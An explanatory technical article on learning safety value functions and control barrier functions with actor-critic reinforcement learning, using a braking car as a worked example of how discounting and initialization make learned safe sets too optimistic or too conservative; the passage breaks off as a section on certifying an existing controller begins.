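# Learning safety value functions and control barrier functions with actor-critic reinforcement learning

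## Safe sets, certificates and actor-critic learning

Safety value functions and control barrier functions assign each state of a controlled system, such as a robot, car or aircraft, a number that indicates whether the system can still avoid a given kind of failure forever from that state. Engineers compute the function from the equations of motion for simple systems, but often train it for complicated ones. They commonly use actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one neural network learns how to act while another learns to predict how well the actions will turn out. The trained function then limits what a controller built for some task may do. Because training yields only an estimate, the set of states classified as safe may be smaller or larger than the true safe set, and part of the difference can result from how training began.

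### Actors and critics

Reinforcement learning treats control as a sequence of decisions. At each time step the system is in a state x, a list of numbers (such as position and speed) that is enough to predict what happens next. The controller picks an action u, the system moves to a next state x' = f(x, u), and a reward function written by the designer returns a number r. A policy π is a rule that gives an action for each state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that control engineers call the environment the plant and the agent the controller, and use costs to minimise instead of rewards. Papers on safety certificates mix the two vocabularies.

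The usual aim in reinforcement learning is to maximise the return, a discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. At ten steps a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from following the policy from that state.

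An actor-critic learner has a policy, called the actor, and a critic, Q(x, u), which estimates the return from taking action u in state x and following the policy afterwards. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes training as alternating between evaluating the current policy and improving it. In the evaluation step, the learner observes one transition and shifts Q(x, u) towards the target r + γQ(x', π(x')). In the improvement step, it changes the actor's parameters in the direction that raises Q(x, π(x)). Because the target includes the critic's own estimate for the next state, targets early in training consist largely of the critic's initial values, and an error at one state can spread to the states that lead there.

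### A car in front of a wall

A designer first specifies the failure set, which contains the states that the system must never enter. The designer also chooses a safety margin g(x), a function of the state x that is negative exactly in the failure set. For example, the state of a car driving towards a wall consists of its distance d to the wall and its speed v, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². Failure means d < 0, so the margin can be g = d.

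Many states outside the failure set are irrecoverable, meaning that no control can prevent a later failure. A car that brakes fully from speed v travels v²/10 before it stops, so it can avoid a wall at distance d only if d ≥ v²/10. At 20 m/s it needs 40 m. If it is only 30 m from the wall at that speed, it has not failed yet, but it will hit the wall at 10 m/s even with the brakes fully on. A controller therefore cannot ensure safety just by refusing at each step to enter a failure state. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) points out that this constraint may become impossible to satisfy. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) presents the fundamental problem of safety-critical control as the fact that an action that looks harmless now can lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

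The maximal safe set contains all states from which some policy avoids failure forever. It is also called the viability kernel or the maximum feasible region. For the car, it is the set of states with d ≥ v²/10. A suitable controller can keep the system in this set indefinitely, but once the system leaves, it fails within finite time.

Smaller safe sets also exist. *The Safety Filter*, a review by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), defines a safe set as any set that contains no failures and in which some policy can keep the system permanently. A set that the system never leaves under a given policy is called forward-invariant. For example, the states in which the car stands still in front of the wall form a safe set. Safe sets like this one are usually easy to find, so the main difficulty is finding one large enough to be useful.

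Real systems also face wind, worn motors and model errors. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter, robust definition, in which a state belongs to the safe set only if a single policy avoids failure under every disturbance within stated bounds. The formulas below omit disturbances for brevity. If they were included, each choice of the best action would be made against the worst disturbance.

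### The worst moment instead of the sum

The safety value of a state under a policy is the lowest margin that the system will ever meet from there:

V^π(x) = min over all t ≥ 0 of g(x_t).

The safety value function V(x) is the same quantity under the best policy for each state. For the car, it has the closed form V = d − v²/10. At 50 m and 20 m/s the value is 10, because the car can at best stop 10 m short of the wall. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 are exactly the maximal safe set. Sign conventions differ between papers. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) uses positive values for failure, while the formulas here follow Oh and colleagues in using values of zero or above for safe states.

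The minimum matters because a sum lets large margins offset a failure. Suppose one trajectory has margins of 10, 10, 10 and −1, and another has margins of 1, 1, 1 and 1. The first has the larger sum, 29 against 4, but it ends in failure. Its minimum is −1, however large the earlier margins are.

The minimum also has a recursive form, which a critic needs if it is to learn from single transitions. The worst margin from now on is either the present one or the worst one still to come:

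V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

*CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters that transfer between robot bodies, states the equation in this form and calls a network that approximates its solution a safety critic. The critic's target is min{g(x), Q(x', π(x'))} instead of the reward plus the discounted future value, and the actor still learns to maximize the critic's output. In practice, learning algorithms use a discounted version of the equation.

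An ordinary sum of rewards can carry the same information if the reward is designed for it. In *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) give a reward of 1 for every step without failure and end the episode at the first failure. With γ = 0.99, a state that can stay safe forever has a value of 100, and a state that must fail within ten steps has a value of at most about 9.6. A threshold between the two separates safe states from irrecoverable ones. This works only if there is an upper limit on how long failure can be delayed from an irrecoverable state. At the threshold of 50 that Tan and colleagues used, an irrecoverable state that can delay failure for more than about 69 steps would be classified as safe. Massiani and colleagues keep the task reward and subtract a penalty for failure. They proved that some finite penalty is always large enough to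 make the optimal policy both safe and optimal for the original task, although designers often cannot compute the size needed.

For small systems, Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability, a method from control theory, can compute V without learning by solving its equation numerically on a grid of states. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 grid points per variable, the car needs 10,000 cells and a system with six variables needs a trillion. Hsu and colleagues and Ganai and colleagues both put the practical limit at about six variables. Deep reinforcement learning avoids the grid and requires only a simulator or a physical system to collect data from. Ganai and colleagues list a safety value learned as early as 2022 on states with 112 dimensions, most of them laser range readings, and in 2026 Oh and colleagues trained one for a simulated four-legged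 robot with 36 state variables. However, a trained network lacks the grid solution's guarantee of being correct up to numerical error, and it may be wrong at any state.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) meets weaker conditions than the safety value function, which makes it possible to write one down or train one without solving for the maximal safe set. In the discrete-time definition that Tan and colleagues use, a function h is a CBF if, for some α above 0 and at most 1,

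- h(x) < 0 for every x in the failure set, and
- wherever h(x) ≥ 0, some allowed action gives h(x') ≥ (1 − α)h(x).

The states with h(x) ≥ 0 are the safe set of h. Three lines show why a controller can keep the system there:

1. Let the system start at a state with h(x₀) ≥ 0.
2. By the second condition some action leads to h(x₁) ≥ (1 − α)h(x₀), which is at least 0 because 1 − α is not negative.
3. The same step applies at x₁ and at every later state, so h(x_t) ≥ 0 for all t, and by the first condition no x_t is a failure.

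Each step of the proof involves only the current state and the next one. A CBF is convenient at run time because the function already encodes all the reasoning about the distant future. However, the second condition must hold at every state in the safe set, and a single state without a suitable action can break the proof. A certificate is any function whose stated conditions prove a set safe if they hold everywhere they are required to.

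The safety value function V is a CBF. The recursive equation implies that the best action never decreases V, so that action satisfies the second condition for every α. Oh and colleagues proved the corresponding result for systems with disturbances. V's safe set is the maximal one, so no valid CBF can have a larger safe set. The same group reports that most of the robust CBFs in the literature certify only part of this set.

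### How a safety filter works

A safety filter sits between a task policy and the system. Hsu and colleagues divide its operation into monitoring, which checks whether the proposed action endangers future safety, and intervention, which changes the action if it does. Given a certificate, the filter can do both by evaluating one function at the next state.

The simplest filter is a switch that passes on the task action if V(x') ≥ 0 and otherwise applies the action with the highest safety value. Suppose the car is 50 m from the wall, moving at 20 m/s, and chooses an action ten times a second, with a task policy that never brakes. Each step reduces the margin by 2 m. The filter does nothing until the car is 40 m away, then brakes at the full 5 m/s² until the car stops at the wall. Hsu and colleagues call this filter the least restrictive one because it overrides only actions that would immediately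 take the system out of the maximal safe set. They also warn that it behaves jerkily. A task policy that keeps pushing against the boundary makes the filter switch on and off.

A CBF allows a smoother intervention. Among all actions with h(x') ≥ (1 − α)h(x), the filter picks the one closest to the task action. With h = d − v²/10 and α = 0.1, the car's margin h may shrink by at most a tenth per step. At 60 m and 20 m/s the margin is 20, and a step without braking reduces it to 18, the lowest value allowed. At 50 m and the same speed the margin is 10 and may fall only to 9, but a step without braking would reduce it to 8. The filter therefore brakes at about 2.5 m/s², half the car's maximum. Braking starts early and gets stronger as the margin shrinks.

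Neither filter needs equations of motion if the critic takes actions as inputs. Q(x, u) already contains the value of the next state, so the switching filter can test Q(x, u) ≥ 0, and the smoother CBF-style filter can test Q(x, u) ≥ (1 − α)V(x). Oh and colleagues compared the two on a simulated four-legged robot while a trained adversary disturbed it. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 100% with the CBF-style filter, 38% with the switching filter and 16% with no filter. In theory, a switching filter with an exact value function would have kept the robot safe from every state in the maximal safe set. Errors in the trained networks probably explain why it did not, since a filter that acts only when the estimated margin reaches zero will act too late if the estimate is slightly too high. The comparison covers one robot in one simulator, so the size of the gap may differ in other settings.

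Filters are attractive because they separate safety from the task. Hsu and colleagues show that, with a perfect filter, a designer can optimise the task policy without considering safety and still reach the best performance that safety permits. For most robots nobody can compute the perfect filter, and the result then holds only as far as the certificate is correct. Certificates also have other uses in learning. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, found them in rewards, critics, training losses and constraints, and as objects for formal verification. *Human-AI Safety* proposes applying filters to chatbots, where the filter would amend a reply before it leads a user into danger, for example by specifying a microwave-safe bowl.

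### Four meanings of "initial guess"

The claim that a learned safe set depends on the initial guess can have four meanings, and papers do not always specify which.

The narrowest meaning is the critic's starting values, which are the numbers in a table or the random weights of a network before any data arrive. Whether they matter depends on the update rule. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a fixed policy the discounted safety update has a single solution, which exact updates reach from any starting values. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) points out that the undiscounted equation has false solutions, because a constant can satisfy it. Any constant at or below the lowest possible margin works, since the minimum of the margin and the constant is then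 always the constant. A critic that starts at such a constant stays at it, and because the constant is negative and safe values are zero or above, the critic classifies every state as unsafe.

The safe set of any given policy lies inside the maximal safe set, as Rao and colleagues state. Suppose that the car's first policy brakes at only 2.5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/5, so its safety value is d − v²/5, and it can keep the car safe at 20 m/s only from 80 m or more. A learner that evaluates this policy perfectly but doesn't improve it finds the correct safe set for the policy, but that set is smaller than it needs to be because half the car's speed-dependent braking ability is unused. The method of So and colleagues evaluates a given policy in this way. They warn that a poor choice of policy leaves a small safe set, and they add a procedure for improving the policy afterwards.

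Designers can also build a guess into the certificate by choosing its form. For example, the advice to keep two seconds' distance corresponds to the function h = d − 2v, where d is distance and v is speed. At 20 m/s, it matches the true boundary of 40 m. It is too strict at lower speeds, requiring 20 m at 10 m/s when 10 m is enough, and dangerous at higher speeds, requiring only 60 m at 30 m/s when the car needs 90 m. More data cannot fix this unless the learner may change the form. So and colleagues report a similar result for a point mass with limited acceleration. When they tried a barrier linear in position and velocity, the only valid setting forbade all movement towards the boundary.

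Designers make a related guess when they label a region as safe and train the network to match the labels. If the region is too large, no valid CBF can satisfy all the training terms, and the network violates the one-step condition somewhere to fit the labels. If it is too small, the result can be valid but leave out much of the true safe set. Using the exact region would solve the problem, but So and colleagues note that anyone who has computed it by reachability already has a certificate and doesn't need to train one.

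The distribution of starting states is the assumption that is easiest to overlook. A critic learns only from the transitions in its data, so the starting states and the policy together determine where data support its estimate. In 2023 experiments on CartPole, a standard cart-and-pole balancing task, Tan and colleagues found that a more diverse range of starting states produced a larger safe set than the usual narrow range. CartPole has only four state variables, which leaves relatively little room for unvisited regions. In the 36-variable systems studied in 2026, training data can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible states.

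These guesses can interact. If the starting policy is overly cautious, it keeps the car far from the wall, so the data contain no examples of late braking. The critic's values near the true boundary then stay close to their initial values. Changing only the random seed would not reveal most of this effect.

### What the two kinds of error cost

A learned safe set is conservative if it leaves out states that are safe, and optimistic if it includes states from which failure is unavoidable. The same set can be both, in different parts of the state space.

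Conservative error reduces performance. The car that relies only on its weak braking policy stays 80 m away from a wall it could approach to 40 m, and in traffic it might never find a gap it accepts. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that took the off-ramp because they could not secure a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway. In the extreme case, a robot never moves, which is safe but useless. If the filter also governs exploration during training, the learner collects no data beyond its estimated safety boundary, so it may never correct a boundary that is too tight. Massiani and colleagues note that methods which restrict exploration for safety often settle on a safe but suboptimal controller.

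An optimistic error breaks the safety guarantee. If the certificate accepts 30 m at 20 m/s, the filter lets the car reach that state without intervening, and by the time it acts, full braking can only reduce the severity of the crash. Optimistic errors are also harder to notice than over-caution, because an overcautious car stops too early every day, whereas an irrecoverable state that the filter wrongly accepts is discovered only when the system enters it.

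A smaller set is not always safer. If the two-second rule is restricted to speeds below 20 m/s, every state it accepts is safe. A car at 18 m/s and 36 m from the wall obeys the rule and could stop in 32.4 m. But to keep obeying the rule it would have to brake at 9 m/s², which it cannot do. The filter then has no action to permit, although the car is in no danger, and what happens next depends on the designer's fallback. A set therefore needs to meet the one-step condition as well as have a cautious boundary. For this reason, researchers measure two quantities in a learned certificate: the share of states where its conditions hold (validity) and the share it classifies as safe (coverage). A good score on one does not imply a good score on the other.

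Researchers deal with poor initialization in different ways. Some try to learn the largest safe set directly, with updates designed to reach the same answer from any starting point. Others alternate between certifying what the current policy can do and improving that policy. A more cautious group starts with a small region known to be safe and keeps the system inside the certified region throughout training, while the region grows. Many control engineers still fix the form of the certificate by hand and use learning to find a policy, or a few coefficients, that fit it.

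## Learning the largest safe set from any starting point

The maximal safe set depends on the system's dynamics, the actions available to the controller and which states count as failures, not on any policy, starting value or hand-chosen form. A learner that solved the equation for the safety value function exactly would therefore find the same set from any starting point, and no valid certificate could certify a larger one. This is the strongest argument for solving safety directly as an optimal control problem instead of guessing a certificate and repairing it. However, the unmodified equation is poorly suited to learning, and the standard fix enlarges the learned set so that it can include unsafe states.

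### From the worst moment to a one-step update

The recursive equation for the safety value follows from the definition in a few lines. From a state x₀, the controller picks actions u₀, u₁, … to make the lowest margin as high as possible:

V(x₀) = max over u₀, u₁, … of min{ g(x₀), g(x₁), g(x₂), … }.

No action can change the first margin, so the maximisation only concerns the later ones:

V(x₀) = min{ g(x₀), max over u₀, u₁, … of min{ g(x₁), g(x₂), … } }.

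Once u₀ has fixed x₁, the best choice of the remaining actions yields V(x₁) by definition. Hence

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

As *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, solving this equation yields the maximal safe set.

We can try to solve the equation by starting with any function V, computing the right-hand side at every state, using the result as the new V, and repeating. This can get stuck at one of the false solutions mentioned earlier. For a car parked 10 m from the wall, every number up to 10 satisfies the equation. The update never enlarges the difference between two value functions, but it is not guaranteed to shrink it, so it is not a contraction. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) notes this for both the fixed-policy equation and the optimal one.

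Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, made the problem learnable by adding a discount factor:

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

We can again read 1 − γ as the probability that the game ends at each step. The score is the current margin if the game ends, and the old equation applies if it continues. For the parked car, the only solution is now V = 10.

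To prove that the update is a contraction, let V and W be any two value functions, and let D be the largest difference between them at any state. We apply one update to both and compare the results at a state x.

1. The term (1 − γ) g(x) is the same in both results and cancels.
2. Two maxima over the same actions differ by at most the largest difference at any next state, which is at most D.
3. Taking the minimum with the same number g(x) cannot increase a difference, because |min{g, a} − min{g, b}| ≤ |a − b|.
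4. The factor γ remains, so the two results differ by at most γD at every state.

Let W be a solution. The update leaves W unchanged, so each update multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ. There can therefore be only one solution, and after k updates the error is at most γᵏ times the initial error. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) describes the practical benefit for grid computations, which can start from any function because discounting shrinks the effect of an incorrect start over time. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) obtained a unique solution in the same way for continuous-time systems in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*.

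In 2019, Fisac and co-authors checked safe sets learned with Q-learning, which learns action values without a separate actor, against analytic and numerical solutions. They then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, about three times as many as grid methods can practically handle. Their update remains a standard starting point, and Rao and colleagues used it in October 2026 to learn the safety value of a policy.

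### Training with a soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic is a widely used algorithm for continuous actions such as braking force. Its actor learns a probability distribution over actions and earns a bonus for keeping that distribution broad, which keeps it exploring. To make it learn safety values, a designer mainly has to change the critic's target. A round of training then runs as follows:

1. The actor controls the system for a while, and the learner stores each transition: the state x, the action u, the margin g(x) and the next state x'.
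2. The learner draws a batch of stored transitions. For each one it samples an action u' from the current actor at x' and computes the target y = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), Q̄(x', u') }. Here Q̄ is a copy of the critic that changes slowly, so that the target does not move with every update.
3. It adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error (Q(x, u) − y)².
4. It adjusts the actor to choose actions with higher Q(x, u), plus the bonus for randomness.
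5. From time to time, it raises γ towards 1 and lowers the weight of the bonus.

The bonus should be used only in the actor's update. Adding it to the critic's target would shift every value and move the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

Step 2 also departs from the equation, because it uses the actor's action instead of the best one. The critic therefore estimates how safe the current actor is. The learned set approaches the maximal safe set only if step 4 eventually finds the best action at every state that matters. Otherwise it stays too small, as in the earlier example of gentle braking, and the contraction proof does not rule this out.

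Raising γ during training is a compromise between speed and accuracy. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, published a schedule that starts at γ = 0.8 and halves the distance to 1 after every twentieth of the training, up to a cap of 0.999999. When they started at 0.99, training became extremely slow and the network did not learn the value function well. For their harder problems, they also fitted the network to the margins before training began. This was unnecessary in theory, since any initialization leads to the same solution, but a finite number of updates may not be enough to undo a bad one, particularly when γ is close to 1.

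*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the distance to an obstacle and the stability of the car's chassis into one margin. It estimates the discounted safety value only from recorded extreme driving, then uses that value as a cost when training a soft actor-critic to swerve on slippery roads. The value function shapes the policy during training but does not guarantee safety. In simulation and on a real vehicle, the controller reached its goal more often and kept larger safety margins than the baselines.

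### The price of discounting

Discounting gives the equation a single solution, but it is not the solution of the original equation. A simple chain of states shows the difference. Suppose that the margin is 1 at every state until the system fails, and −1 from then on, and that no action can prevent failure after n steps. The true safety value is −1 at every state of the chain. Let vₙ be the discounted value n steps before failure. Then v₀ = −1, and each earlier state satisfies

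vₙ = (1 − γ) · 1 + γ vₙ₋₁.

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives 1 − vₙ = γ(1 − vₙ₋₁). The distance from 1 starts at 2 and shrinks by a factor of γ per step, so vₙ = 1 − 2γⁿ, which is positive once γⁿ falls below one half. At γ = 0.99, the learner therefore classifies a state as safe even if failure is certain, as long as the failure is at least 69 steps away. At ten steps per second, it detects certain failure less than seven seconds in advance.

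The car in front of the wall behaves similarly. Full braking maximizes the distance to the wall at every later step, so it is also the best policy under discounting, and the discounted value can be computed directly. The table assumes ten steps a second, a speed of 20 m/s and a margin equal to the distance to the wall, which is negative past the wall. The true boundary is 40 m from the wall.

| γ | Chain: failures missed if at least this far away | Car: closest distance accepted | Speed at impact from there | Updates until at most 1% of the starting error remains |
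|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 steps | 22 m | 13 m/s | 90 |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 35 m | 7 m/s | 459 |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 39.5 m | 2 m/s | 4,603 |

A higher γ gives a more accurate boundary, but the error from the starting values shrinks more slowly. With exact updates at γ = 0.999999, the last value in the 2021 schedule, reducing that error to 1% of its original size would take about 4.6 million updates.

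Discounting can raise the computed value above the true value V but never lower it. Because V never exceeds the present margin g, a discounted update applied to V gives (1 − γ)g + γV, which is at least V. Further updates preserve this inequality, so the discounted solution is at or above V everywhere. An exact solution of the discounted equation therefore includes every safe state, but it can also include states from which failure is unavoidable. For a safety certificate this is the worse kind of error, and it remains even with perfect training data and unlimited computation. Rao and co-authors therefore qualify their use of the update, stating that the sign of the value identifies a policy's safe set as γ approaches 1.

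The scale of the margin also affects the learned set, although it does not change the true safe set. If the margin on the chain is 10 before failure instead of 1, the discounted value is 10 − 11γⁿ, and at γ = 0.99 the learner misses failures as few as 10 steps away. If the margin is 1 before failure and −10 afterwards, it misses only failures at least 239 steps away. A designer can therefore reduce the optimism by capping large positive margins or giving failures more negative ones. But the learned boundary then depends on a hand-chosen quantity, whereas the original problem depended only on the sign of g. Requiring the value to exceed a positive threshold also excludes more doomed states, but it may exclude safe states whose trajectories pass close to failure.

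*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) attributes the difficulty to γ, which must be below 1 for training to be stable but approach 1 for the value to be accurate. It replaces the one-step target with a multi-step one. The learner draws a random number of steps n, takes the lowest margin observed over those steps, and includes the critic's estimate for the state after them only with probability δⁿ. A parameter λ sets the average n to 1/(1 − λ). Any δ below 1 makes the update a contraction, and the solution approaches the undiscounted value as λ approaches 1, so stability and accuracy no longer depend on the same parameter.

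Their target reduces the bias but does not remove it at fixed settings. On the chain, with λ and δ both at 0.99, a similar calculation puts the first missed failure at 167 steps instead of 69. Chen's team reports better boundaries and margins than with one-step targets for a simulated and a real humanoid robot. However, the method evaluates a given policy, so on its own it finds the set that policy can keep safe rather than the maximal safe set.

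### Adding a goal reverses the error

The reach-avoid problem asks the system to reach a target set without failing on the way. Let ℓ(x) be a second margin that is zero or above exactly in the target. In the sign convention used here, the discounted equation of Hsu and colleagues is

V(x) = (1 − γ) min{ g(x), ℓ(x) } + γ min{ g(x), max{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) } }.

The difference comes from the first term, which sets the value if the game ends early. Ending early counts as success only if the system is already in the target, whereas in the safety-only equation it counts as success if the system has not yet failed. Discounting therefore makes the value estimate pessimistic about distant success instead of optimistic about distant failure.

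Suppose that a system moves along a chain of states without ever failing and reaches the target after n steps, with ℓ = −1 before the target and g = ℓ = 1 inside it. The discounted value is 2γⁿ − 1, which exactly mirrors the earlier result. At γ = 0.99, the learner now rejects states that are 69 or more steps from the target, although all of them reach it.

The 2021 paper proves this in general. The set for any γ below 1 lies inside the true reach-avoid set, never shrinks as γ increases, and under mild conditions approaches the true set as γ approaches 1. The paper notes that the earlier safety-only equation has no such guarantee. It also proves that tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate number for each state and action, converges to the discounted solution from any starting values, provided it keeps trying every action in every state, which is a demanding condition.

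The reach-avoid equation can also certify permanent safety, but the designer has to choose a target where the system is known to be able to remain safe, because the problem ends when the system reaches it. For the car, the stationary states in front of the wall are a suitable target, since every state in the maximal safe set can reach them by braking. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so a designer would have to supply some other safe set, such as a holding pattern. The certified set would then leave out states that can avoid failure forever but cannot reach the pattern safely. The method therefore still depends on an initial guess, which is now the choice of target. A poor choice makes the certified set smaller, but the set is still safe as long as the target is.

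*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts a similar problem without shrinking the set. Its value is the expectation of βᵀ, where β is the discount factor and T is the time when the system first reaches a safe base set, with βᵀ replaced by zero if the system fails first. A late arrival adds little to the value, but always a positive amount, so for a fixed policy, the same states have positive value with and without discounting. In a trained network, the values for very late arrivals are hard to distinguish from zero, so the network's accuracy limits how late an arrival it can detect in practice.

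Experiments from 2021 show both the appeal of the min-and-max objective and the limits of its guarantee. In one task, a point particle had to pass obstacles. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a sum of costs found a decent reach-avoid set only when the penalty for failure was suitable, while the reach-avoid objective needed no such tuning. With two thin obstacles, the sum-of-costs method failed in the region behind them, even when every collision ended the training episode.

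However, replacing the table with a neural network removed the guarantee of under-approximation. Hsu's team measured the false-success rate, which counts states where the network predicted success but the learned policy failed. The rate was 6.6% and 7.9% for two versions of a simple car with three state variables. It was 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% for a pursuit game, each with six state variables. Simulating the learned policy forward at run time reduced the rate to zero for both cars, provided the simulator was accurate. Later work has handled much larger systems, but the theorem still applies only to the exact solution.

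### A reward of 1 until failure

The second main route leaves the reinforcement-learning algorithm unchanged and puts safety into the reward. With the reward of Tan and colleagues, 1 per step until failure, the optimal value V* takes only three forms:

- At a failure, V* = 0.
- At a state from which some policy avoids failure forever, V* = 1/(1 − γ).
- At an irrecoverable state that can delay failure for at most k steps, V* = (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

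The theorem assumes an upper bound H on the number of steps for which any irrecoverable state can delay failure. All such states then have values of at most (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ), so a gap separates them from the safe ones. Choose any threshold R above this number and no higher than 1/(1 − γ), and let h = V* − R. The function h is a control barrier function:

1. At a failure, h = −R, which is negative.
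2. If h(x) ≥ 0, then V*(x) lies above the gap, so x belongs to the maximal safe set.
3. From x, some action leads to another state in that set, where V* has the same value. Hence h(x') = h(x), which satisfies the one-step condition h(x') ≥ (1 − α)h(x) for every α.

For any threshold in the gap, the safe set of h is the largest one. Discounting changes the values but not the boundary, as long as H is a bound. If it is not, the values can again be too optimistic, as with the safety-only equation. In the earlier example with a threshold of 50, the error also appeared about 69 steps from failure, because both methods then place the boundary where γⁿ falls to one half.

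The width of the gap is γᴴ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, values range from 0 to 100, and the gap is about 90 at H = 10, 37 at H = 100, and less than 1 at H = 500. A system that reacts quickly to its controls, such as a small balancing robot, can therefore tolerate large errors in the learned values. A loaded ship or a slowly overheating reactor may be doomed for hundreds of steps before it fails, so its doomed and safe states can have almost the same value. Raising γ to 0.999 widens the gap at H = 500 to about 606, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, but the learner then needs about ten times as many updates to remove the effect of its starting point.

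A trained critic only approximates V*. Tan's second theorem allows for an error of less than ε at every state, provided that ε is below half the gap. For H = 10 and γ = 0.99, the paper gives a permissible error of about 47 and calls the bound very permissive. The theorem's own condition, γᴴ/(2(1 − γ)), gives about 45. (The formula printed next to the figure of 47 has 1 − γᴴ in place of γᴴ, and would give about 5.)

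A filter that intervenes gently needs an error well below 45, because the theorem also requires α ≥ 2ε/(1/(1 − γ) + ε − R). With an error near 45, R has to be about 55 and α has to be 1, which allows the filter to do nothing until the next step would leave the safe set. The team's experiments used R = 50 and α = 0.1, for which the condition permits an error of only about 2.6. At H = 500, the error can be at most 0.33, whatever the threshold. A low average training error does not show that these limits are met, because they apply to the largest error at any state, which nobody can measure by sampling a continuous state space.

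### Discounting without moving the boundary

Several papers from 2026 look for a discounted equation whose zero boundary is exactly right at every γ. In *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) object that earlier discounted formulations made reachability compatible with reinforcement learning but gave values that do not accurately represent the true safe set. They propose a running cost that is zero outside the target and negative inside it. Their proofs concern a system that tries to reach the target, and they obtain the safety problem by having the controller maximise the total instead of minimising it. The reward is then zero outside the failure set and negative inside it, so the maximum discounted total is negative if failure is unavoidable and zero otherwise. Because this total is an ordinary sum, standard algorithms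 can learn it without a special critic target.

In a companion paper, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, keep the minimum over time but discount the margins themselves. For safety, and in discrete time, the value is the lowest γᵗg(xₜ) along the best trajectory, and the update becomes

V(x) = min{ g(x), γ max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

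Multiplying a margin by a positive number cannot change its sign, so the value is negative exactly when failure is unavoidable. The contraction argument from above still works because γ multiplies the only term that contains V. The proof guarantees convergence from any bounded starting function. The infinite-horizon version omits the pre-training on margins that the team uses for finite horizons.

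The chain shows that the exact sign is sensitive to small errors. A state n steps from failure has the value −γⁿ, which is negative for every n but approaches zero as n grows. A safe state has the value 0 exactly, however large its margin, because the discounted margins shrink towards zero over an infinite future. A car parked 10 m from the wall therefore receives the same value as one parked 100 m away. At γ = 0.99, a network error of 0.01 can hide any failure 459 or more steps away.

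The summed version has the same shape. If the reward is −1 per step after failure, the value is −γⁿ/(1 − γ), which is Tan's V* minus the highest threshold the theorem allows. These methods therefore still lose information about distant failures. The exact solution of the 2019 equation gets the sign wrong, whereas the exact solution here has the correct sign but the network must be accurate enough to reproduce it. A filter also cannot use a value that is zero throughout the safe set to detect a shrinking margin, so it can only switch on at the boundary and cannot brake progressively.

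A bounded horizon avoids some of this. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) extends the horizon in stages and passes the exact value backwards from the end, so it needs no discount to converge. If a designer adds a discount anyway, it scales the margins without changing their signs, so safe states can keep positive values. However, a value computed for K steps does not account for failures after step K.

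Comparisons with grid solutions support the 2026 theory on small problems. Solanki's team found that learned values on a classical benchmark approached those from a numerical solver. El-Hajj's team tested two systems, the first of which was a double integrator, a point mass with two state variables whose controller sets its acceleration to try to reach a target. The learned values closely matched the reference, but every state could eventually reach the target, so there was no boundary between states that could and could not reach it to compare.

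The second, more informative test used a car with three state variables, constant speed and limited steering that had to avoid a circular region. The team computed the undiscounted solution with a grid toolbox over a long horizon and compared its zero contour with that of the learned function. The contours lined up well in the plots, although the discount factor was at most about 0.95 per step. At that level, the 2019 equation would miss failures 14 steps away on the chain. The paper gives no misclassification rate for the car.

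The learner in these experiments also had advantages that an actor-critic normally lacks. The program used the equations of motion to simulate every candidate action from each sampled state and took the best, so there was no actor that could settle on a poor policy. El-Hajj and colleagues classify this as approximate dynamic programming and describe learning from sampled trajectories as an extension. They also leave open whether training converges once a network replaces the exact value function. Each round applies the update and then fits the network to the results, and the fitting can enlarge errors that the update just reduced.

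## Certifying the policy at hand and then improving it

Most of the methods above search directly for the safest possible behaviour. A less ambitious approach starts from an existing controller, such as an autopilot or a simple braking rule, and learns the set of states from which that controller avoids failure forever. This set is usually smaller than the maximal safe set, but if the evaluation is exact, every state in it is safe. The learner can then improve the controller and evaluate it again.

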